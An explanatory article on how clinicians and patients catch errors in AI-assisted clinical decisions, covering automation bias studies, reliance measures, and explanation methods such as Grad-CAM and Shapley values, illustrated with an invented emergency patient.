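# Explaining AI-assisted clinical decisions to patients and staff so that human teams can catch errors

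## What an AI-assisted clinical decision is, and who explains it to whom

An AI-assisted clinical decision is a decision about a patient's diagnosis or treatment in which a computer system supplies a finding, a score, a suggestion or a draft, and a clinician decides what to do with it. Older decision aids mostly ran on rules that programmers wrote. Newer systems derive their outputs from patterns in large collections of past cases or text, which makes them more capable but their mistakes harder to foresee. Hospitals rely on doctors, nurses, pharmacists and sometimes patients to notice those mistakes.

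Regulators rely on them too. The World Health Organization's guidance on large AI models calls for qualified professionals to take part in deployment and use. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight measures that let people monitor high-risk systems and intervene. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published a principle on how well human and machine perform as a team. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compares these expectations with 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025, and finds that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either.

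### Four kinds of tool

An AI image reader analyses an X-ray, a scan or a photograph and outputs a finding, often with a probability and a mark on the picture. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the 2025 report by Angus, Khera and colleagues on a meeting held by the medical journal JAMA, gives the example of software that screens for diabetic damage to the retina. In a hospital, the person who acts on the output is usually a radiologist, or an emergency doctor who has to start treatment before the radiologist has looked at the image. According to the same report, 90% of US health systems have adopted some form of imaging AI. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, most of them for imaging, had 1,430 entries by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. All but 54 came to market by a streamlined route, in which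 the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

A risk score takes data from the electronic record, such as pulse, blood results and age, and outputs a number or an alert. A common example is the sepsis alert, which warns a nurse or ward doctor that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI of this kind within their record systems in 2024. Most hospitals checked such models for accuracy and bias, though fewer checked all or most of the models they ran. These checks matter because a model in wide use can still perform poorly. Angus and colleagues mention a sepsis alert that spread before any peer-reviewed evaluation and turned out to have high rates of both missed cases and false alarms.

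A large language model (LLM) generates text. An LLM assistant takes a clinician's question or part of a patient's record and produces text such as a summary of the research, a list of possible diagnoses, or a draft reply to a patient's message. The clinician who typed the question acts on the answer and may be the only person who reads it.

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. The clinician can check the draft against their memory of the consultation, but people who read the note later have only the note. Angus and colleagues point out that some scribes also suggest possible diagnoses or treatments, so a product bought to save typing can end up influencing care.

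The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI in their practices. The chart in AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) splits that figure into 72% who use at least one tool and 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers. The 9% matter because a doctor who does not know that a practice has an AI tool is badly placed to question its output. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Another 28% of physicians used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, a category that covers more than ambient scribes, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

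### From output to treatment: one patient

Mrs Adler, an invented patient, is 74 and arrives at an emergency department coughing and short of breath. Her heart is failing and fluid is backing up into her lungs, but nobody knows this yet. On an X-ray, such fluid can look much like pneumonia.

An ambient scribe records the conversation while the doctor takes Mrs Adler's history. Mrs Adler mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The draft note omits this, and the doctor, with six people waiting, signs it. A risk score then crosses its threshold, and an alert for possible sepsis appears on the nurse's screen with a prompt for antibiotics and intravenous fluids. The image reader marks a patch at the base of the right lung and displays "pneumonia, 87%". The doctor asks an LLM assistant which antibiotic to give. The assistant, whose input is the signed note, recommends a penicillin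 and gives a paragraph of reasons.

Each of these outputs can come with a machine explanation, meaning anything the AI system shows to account for its output. For Mrs Adler, the explanations are a heat map over the X-ray, a list of the measurements that raised her sepsis score, and the assistant's paragraph. These explanations may not match what actually produced the outputs. The heat map shows the doctor where to look on the film, but it doesn't help with the main question of whether the patch is infection or fluid.

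In US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on this kind of explanation. Under FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, software can fall outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, it is intended to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. FDA recommends that the display also show unknowns, such as missing or unexpected input data. An entry reading "allergy status: not found" would have helped Mrs Adler. FDA may decline to enforce the device rules for software that suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software that analyses an image remains a device no matter how well it shows the basis for its output. So does software for urgent decisions,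 because FDA considers that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. Mrs Adler's sepsis alert would presumably fail the condition for that reason. Hospitals can still use a product that fails, but its maker has to meet the device rules. Because the condition concerns only what the software is meant to enable, a doctor with six people waiting may still not review the basis of a recommendation.

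At eight in the evening the emergency doctor hands Mrs Adler over to the ward team, the second party to the decision. The team receives a clinician's explanation, which is what a member of staff tells a colleague or patient about a decision, including the part that AI played. If the doctor reports "right-sided pneumonia, needs antibiotics and fluids", the team will reasonably assume that a colleague made the diagnosis. If the doctor instead says that the software identified pneumonia, that no radiologist has read the X-ray, and that Mrs Adler's ankles are swollen, the team knows that the reading is unconfirmed and that one sign suggests a heart problem. Strong and colleagues count explaining a system's behaviour to colleagues and patients among the "hidden work" of AI, along with checking outputs and settling disagreements. Measures of time saved tend to leave this work out.

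The doctor also has to explain the plan to Mrs Adler. She cannot judge the X-ray, but she knows about her throat. If the doctor tells her the drug is a penicillin, she can stop the error immediately. If the doctor only mentions "antibiotics", she probably will not. The nurse then starts the drip.

### What an explanation is for

People want explanations of AI-assisted decisions for different reasons and do not always say which. Some want to catch errors, so the explanation must include something that a person can check against the patient. Others want to respect the patient's choice, since Mrs Adler can hardly weigh a treatment without knowing what the advice is based on. Hospitals, courts and families want explanations that show who was responsible when care goes wrong. Makers and managers want explanations that encourage staff and patients to accept the tool.

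An explanation can serve one purpose and fail another. The heat map may reassure the doctor, and so win acceptance, while making the wrong treatment more likely. A careful conversation about consent can leave Mrs Adler free to refuse without helping anyone find her heart failure. A note in the record that software contributed to the diagnosis will help an investigator next month, but by then she will already have been given the drip.

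Research in this field has often measured acceptance. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust explicitly. Forty-one of those relied on participants' self-reports, and only six used measures that compare trust with the system's reliability. Trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the tool rose in 28 studies. Strong and colleagues caution against reading such rises as evidence of well-judged reliance, because a clinician who trusts every output a little more will accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones.

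Assigning responsibility is likewise different from catching errors. Thirteen of the papers in that review held that the clinician remains responsible. Two pointed out that influence over the decision had spread to vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow. Naming the emergency doctor as responsible establishes who must answer for Mrs Adler's treatment, but it does not ensure that a second person reads her X-ray.

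The measures that increase doctors' trust in AI may also differ from those patients need. The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Physicians ranked clear liability rules first, requirements for patient consent sixth, and requirements to disclose AI use to patients last.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

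Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to overlook what the machine does not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong AI output, as when the nurse gives Mrs Adler fluids that her failing heart cannot handle. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no warning, as when a pharmacist fails to stop the penicillin because no allergy alert appeared.

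*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a single experiment that produced both errors. In it, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in another third, and missed it but flagged a safe one in the rest. The errors, as a share of scenarios, were as follows.

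| Alerts | Student missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | Student withheld a safe medicine (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students were not good at this task unaided, so only the gap between 49.1% and 77.8% can be attributed to the wrong alerts. The commission errors are more striking. Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check, and each alert gave direct access to a standard drug reference. The warning was plainly not enough, and because every student received it, the experiment cannot show whether it helped at all. However, these were students in a simulation, and the simulated system was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

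Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with simulated ratings presented as coming from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reports from practice describe similar problems. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, one participant describes reviewers who "just buy the AI's decision". *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on LLMs in infectious-disease advice, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a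 quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%.

Omission errors are particularly hard to catch with explanations. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classes a case as normal. Yet machine explanations usually accompany a finding or an alert, so when the software flags nothing, there may be nothing to explain. For example, a heat map will not show the pharmacist an allergy that is missing from the note.

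The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. General distrust would not achieve this. In the prescribing experiment, students who ignored correct alerts would have gone back to missing about half of the dangerous medicines. Overall accuracy can hide a failure to reject wrong advice. If an AI reads 90 of 100 images correctly, a doctor who always agrees with it will also be right on 90, but will catch none of the ten errors. Researchers who study reliance therefore count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

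Those ten cases are the reason for keeping a doctor in the decision. A general warning that the system is sometimes wrong did not protect the students in Lyell and colleagues' study from its errors, even though they had a reliable reference at hand. What do people need to know, and when, to catch the errors they are there to catch?

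## How a care team catches or misses a wrong AI output

A wrong AI output reaches the patient unless the care team completes several steps. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, such reliance requires people to recognise wrong advice and act on that recognition. In a hospital, the person who spots an error is often not the person who gives the drug, so a care team needs more steps. Someone has to form a view of the patient independently of the AI, notice that the output conflicts with it, decide correctly which of the two is wrong, and tell whoever is about to act. That colleague then has to change what they were going to do.

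Mrs Adler's team can fail at any of these points. The emergency doctor may look at the X-ray with "pneumonia, 87%" already on it and never consider what else the patch could be. The doctor gets further with the allergy, knowing the truth about it but not noticing that the note differs. A nurse who sees Mrs Adler's swollen ankles may suspect heart failure but decide the software is probably right. Another nurse may be sure the fluids are wrong but say nothing to a busy doctor, or may speak up and be overruled.

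### The chain in numbers

Suppose the AI produces 100 wrong outputs and the team's chance of success at each step is the invented figure below. Each chance applies only to the outputs for which the team succeeded at every earlier step, so the chances multiply.

| Step | Chance of success | Outputs the team can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds an independent view | 0.6 | 60 |
| That person notices the disagreement | 0.8 | 48 |
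| That person resolves it correctly | 0.7 | 34 |
| That person says so | 0.8 | 27 |
| The colleague acts on it | 0.9 | 24 |

The team stops about 24 of the 100 wrong outputs, although no step fails more than four times in ten. If the chance of an independent view rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the team stops about 36. If colleagues responded every time instead of nine times in ten, the total would rise only to about 27. Encouraging staff to speak up has a similar limit, because doctors can't report doubts they don't have.

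The figure of 36 is probably optimistic. It is based on the assumption that people who newly form their own view do the later steps as well as those who already had one. The extra cases may be harder, and the people reviewing them may be less sure of themselves.

Hospitals often respond to errors by adding a second checker, who helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. If a pharmacist also had a 24% chance of stopping each wrong output, regardless of what the doctor had done, the pharmacist would stop about 18 of the 76 that got past the doctor, for a total of 42. But if the pharmacist saw the same output along with the doctor's agreement, and held an independent view in only one in ten of the cases that the doctor missed, the pharmacist would stop only about 3 more, for a total of 27, with the other chances unchanged.

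A colleague's agreement can mislead the second checker as much as the software does. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. So if the emergency doctor passes on the software's reading as "right-sided pneumonia", the ward team may be no better protected than if they had seen the software's label themselves.

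An AI can also fail to check a clinician's work independently. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had clinicians diagnose written cases, then paste each case and their answers into a customised version of OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers still influenced its analysis.

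People and software can also make the same mistake without either influencing the other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, which were shown to the doctor or hidden at random. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden. The difference may be due to chance (P = .09), and the authors' affiliations include the assistant's maker. The AI could not have influenced the doctors who didn't see its suggestions. One likely reason their mistakes still overlapped is that the assistant heard only what came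 up in the conversation. If the doctor did not ask the patient about swollen ankles, neither the doctor nor the AI knew about them.

### Measuring reliance

When a clinician and an AI disagree, the result depends on whether the clinician switches to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues defined two measures of this in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept their own answer, counting only cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the ideal as a score of 1 on both.

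Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that a person who had already reached the same answer has not clearly relied on the system.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only the influential features, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Examples apparently made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

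Together the measures give the accuracy of a clinician who uses the AI. Sort all cases by who was right at first. Where both were right, the final answer is right. Where the clinician was wrong and the AI right, the final answer is right in a share of cases equal to RAIR. Where the clinician was right and the AI wrong, it is right in a share equal to RSR. Where both were wrong, it stays wrong. So:

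assisted accuracy = share both right + (share clinician wrong, AI right × RAIR) + (share clinician right, AI wrong × RSR)

Suppose a clinician is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI in 90, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18, only the clinician in 8, and neither in 2. With a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.5, the clinician ends up right in 72 + 12.6 + 4 = 88.6 cases. This is better than the clinician's own 80, but slightly worse than the AI's 90 and worse than the 98 that perfect reliance would give.

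The formula assumes that the clinician reaches a judgement before seeing the AI's, which often does not happen in practice. It also assumes that a clinician who agrees with a correct AI does not then change to a wrong answer, and that when both are wrong, seeing the AI's answer does not lead the clinician to the right one. The last assumption is reasonable for a yes-or-no question but weaker for an open diagnosis, since a doctor who suspects asthma and sees "pneumonia" might think again and correctly diagnose heart failure. The formula also counts every error equally. RAIR and RSR are not fixed traits of a person, so figures from one tool or set of cases may not hold for another.

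RSR also covers only part of how a team catches a wrong AI output. It applies only when a clinician already has the right answer, and it doesn't measure whether that clinician tells anyone.

### How strongly wrong advice influences doctors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides the patient's next step. The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the average share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

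| Experience | Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

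The system could also display a heat map. The experiment did not compare readings with and without the map, so it cannot show whether the map helped or harmed, but the map did not prevent the errors.

As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the third column, so part of the drop may come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate an RSR from this study either. Hospitals cannot use the experiment to estimate how many errors to expect, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers.

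*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* fills part of this gap, because its nine readers checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected these readers better than it protected the radiologists in the mammography study, but the groups were tiny.

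Missing AI marks can do as much harm as wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI. Human checking therefore failed at its first step, because the readers could hardly form an independent view of something they had barely looked at. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

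In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied how physicians trained to evaluate LLM output critically respond when it contains errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included this training. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM assistant. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

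Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because only three of the second group's six cases contained planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss in them was about 23 points before adjustment.

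Qazi and colleagues show that these physicians still made errors of this kind after 20 hours of training. The course may have helped, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. No group worked without AI either, so we don't know whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. A warning beside the advice might work differently from a course taken beforehand.

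### When the AI alone is more accurate

A human check may not be worth having if the AI is more accurate than the clinician. When the two disagree, the clinician is then more likely to be wrong and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) provided much of the support for this objection in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. At the end of 2023, they asked 50 US physicians to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google, and half had only the conventional resources. The two groups scored almost the same. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored far higher than either group.

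GPT-4 is now an old model, but the groups ranked in the same order in later trials. Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians the customised version described above, which compared its diagnoses with theirs and commented on the differences. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues asked 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases. Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. The trials used different cases and scoring, so the rows below can't be compared with each other.

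| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first | 87% or 90%, depending on the part of the paper |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between assisted clinicians and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the kidney trial, where participants lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. In 178 answers, the participant was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these, a RAIR of 47.8%, and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. This is reassuring, but it is not an RSR because the 69 appear to include answers on which GPT-5 was also right.

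Radiologists have shown the same tendency. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to "automation neglect," meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved.

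The formula shows that clinicians working with an AI do better than the AI alone only if the errors they catch outnumber the correct answers they reject. This gets harder as the AI improves, because it makes fewer errors to catch and gives more correct answers to reject. A clinician who is right in 80 of 100 cases, catches half of the AI errors they could catch, and works with an AI that is right in 90 cases needs a RAIR above 0.78 to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right in 97 cases, the clinician needs a RAIR above 0.94, about twice what the kidney specialists and their colleagues achieved.

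The objection is sound for accuracy in written cases. It is weaker as an argument about hospitals, partly because an AI that diagnoses written cases relies on people who have already questioned and examined the patient, chosen what matters and written it down. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), for example, physicians saw a heart tracing, while GPT-4, which could not read images at the time, received a description that named the abnormality. The researchers thought this difference was unlikely to explain their results, but on a ward someone would have had to spot the abnormality before describing it to GPT-4.

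The AI is not always more accurate, either. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 systematic review of 4,609 studies of clinical LLMs in which the models beat their human comparators in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models won less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Risk scores can do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed, found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals could not safely have left the model to work alone, but the clinicians who used it had not recognised how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

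The best evidence from real patients supports people and AI working together. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or with the usual two readers. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. Automation bias evidently did not cancel the benefit, but the trial does not show whether the human readers are necessary, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone.

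Another reply to the objection is that two clinicians with the same average accuracy can let very different errors through. The clinician in the earlier example, with a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.5, was right in 88.6 of 100 cases. A clinician with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.05 would also be right in 88.6. The first catches four of the eight AI errors that a person could catch, and the second catches almost none. If one of those eight is a penicillin prescription for someone with Mrs Adler's allergy, the second clinician is less safe because they are more likely to miss it.

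Accounting for severity can also change whether the clinician does better than the AI alone. The first clinician catches 4 AI errors but rejects 5.4 correct answers, which is worse than the AI alone on a simple count. If each AI error would have done twice as much harm as each rejected correct answer, the clinician's checking does more good than harm. It is equally possible that severity favors the AI, since some of the 93 correct suggestions that went unused in the kidney trial may have concerned the most dangerous diseases. None of the three trials in the table scored errors by the harm they would cause. The case for a human check is strongest when the person knows something the AI does not, such as an allergy missing from the note, and weakest when both have the same information.

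Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would avoid many pointless disagreements, but it depends on the AI rarely being both confident and wrong. If "pneumonia, 87%" counted as confident, no clinician would read Mrs Adler's X-ray.

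## What machine explanations show, and whether they match what the model did

A clinician who reads Mrs Adler's X-ray has more information than the label alone. The heat map, the list of factors behind her sepsis score or the assistant's paragraph might give someone reason to doubt an output, or help them judge whether it is right when they disagree with it. Whether it does depends on what the explanation contains and how it was produced.

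A machine explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg set out this distinction for language software, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026). Suppose the image reader had learned that films marked "portable" usually come from very sick patients, and labelled Mrs Adler's film "pneumonia" because of that mark. A heat map over the base of her right lung would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the mark in the corner, which would look absurd but be far more useful to the doctor.

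### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a model's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way to compute one. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of small grids. Each grid belongs to one pattern that the network learned in training, and each cell holds the strength of that pattern in one part of the picture. The network combines the grids into a score for each possible label. Grad-CAM then works backwards from one score, here the score for pneumonia:

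weight of pattern k: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat in cell (i, j): L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

In these formulas, y is the pneumonia score, Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k in the cell at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The term ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the score changes when that strength increases slightly. Its average over all cells is the pattern's weight, which is positive if the pattern raises the score and negative if it lowers it. The second formula adds up the weighted patterns in each cell and replaces any negative total with zero. The software then stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

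If two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.4, a cell where their strengths are 3 and 2 has a total of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and it lights up. A cell where the strengths are 1 and 4 has a total of 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, which the method sets to zero. The second cell held evidence against pneumonia, but on screen it looks the same as a cell with no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values to show what supports the chosen label. In Mrs Adler's case, the map therefore cannot show the doctor any sign of heart failure that lowered the pneumonia score.

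The map is also coarse. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example networks, the grid has 14 cells on each side, so each cell would be about 2.5 cm across on a film 35 cm wide. This is enough to show when the brightest region lies over a pacemaker or outside the lungs, which would be a good reason to distrust the label. But the map cannot help when the network has responded to the right place and given the wrong diagnosis.

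### Factor contributions

A risk score usually depends on named measurements, so its explanation can list how much each one added. Many tools calculate these amounts with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Measurements interact, though. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and how much a high level adds to the risk can depend on whether the model already has the heart rate. To account for this, Shapley's method adds the measurements in every possible order and averages each one's effect.

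Suppose Mrs Adler's sepsis risk is 10% at baseline, 18% with her lactate alone, 12% with her heart rate alone and 26% with both. The table gives each factor's effect in percentage points.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 26 − 18 = 8 |
| Heart rate first | 26 − 12 = 14 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 11 | 5 |

The nurse would see "lactate +11, heart rate +5". The two numbers add up to 16, which is exactly the distance from the baseline of 10% to the score of 26%. For a model with n factors, the contribution of factor i is:

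φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in the group, and v is the model's output when it has only the factors in brackets. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before factor i.

With 46 factors there are about 70 trillion groups, so software such as SHAP, a popular program for this purpose, generally has to use shortcuts or estimates. It also needs a way to represent "without lactate", since most models need a value in every field. A common method is to substitute values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient has. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, acknowledge that people can exploit SHAP to produce misleading explanations, and cite advice to keep such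 combinations out of the calculation.

A list like this can expose a wrong input. If the laboratory measured Mrs Adler's lactate as 1.2 and someone typed 12, the nurse could see from the entry "lactate 12, +11 points" which number to check. With the correct value, the risk would be close to the 12% that her heart rate alone gives.

Now suppose the lactate really is high, because Mrs Adler's weak heart is not pumping enough blood to her tissues. Most patients with high lactate in the training data had infections, so the model learned to treat high lactate as a sign of sepsis even in patients with heart failure. The four risks are still 10%, 18%, 12% and 26%, so the nurse sees the same list. This time every entry is accurate, but the score is still wrong. Shapley values divide the model's output among its inputs and don't measure whether that output is correct. To catch the error, the nurse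 would already have to know that heart failure can raise lactate.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Some image tools display past cases instead. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the software finds the archived images whose lists are closest to the new one. The doctor might see five old X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. If three of the five patients turned out to have heart failure, the doctor has a reason to question a label of "pneumonia" that a heat map could not give. But if the archive has few heart failure patients, it may offer only misleading matches. The matches show which images the network treats as alike, but not what feature they share or whether that feature determined the label. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found some promising results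 for explanations by example, but considered the evidence methodologically fragile.

A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would have changed the output. For a risk score, this can be a single sentence. If the sepsis alert appears at a risk of 20%, Mrs Adler's explanation could read "no alert if lactate were normal", because her heart rate alone gives a risk of 12%.

Images are harder, because the software has to produce a realistic picture that differs only in ways that matter to the model. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a method that adds lesions to a photograph of a healthy retina to make it look diseased, while keeping the blood vessels that make it recognisably the same patient's. A doctor who compares the two pictures can see what the model responds to, including colour or texture, which a heat map can't separate from location.

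The image generator may add changes of its own. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports a check in which three independent classifiers examined altered images of bowel tumours, and their outputs also moved in the intended direction. This suggests that the alterations resemble a real feature of the disease. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful to the original model, because the other classifiers might not respond to a flaw peculiar to that model.

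### A readable model and the asthma rule

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. A well-known pneumonia study shows the benefit. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers rejected them as too risky.

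The reason was that a less accurate but readable system had learned from the same data that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors on the project, who thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low.

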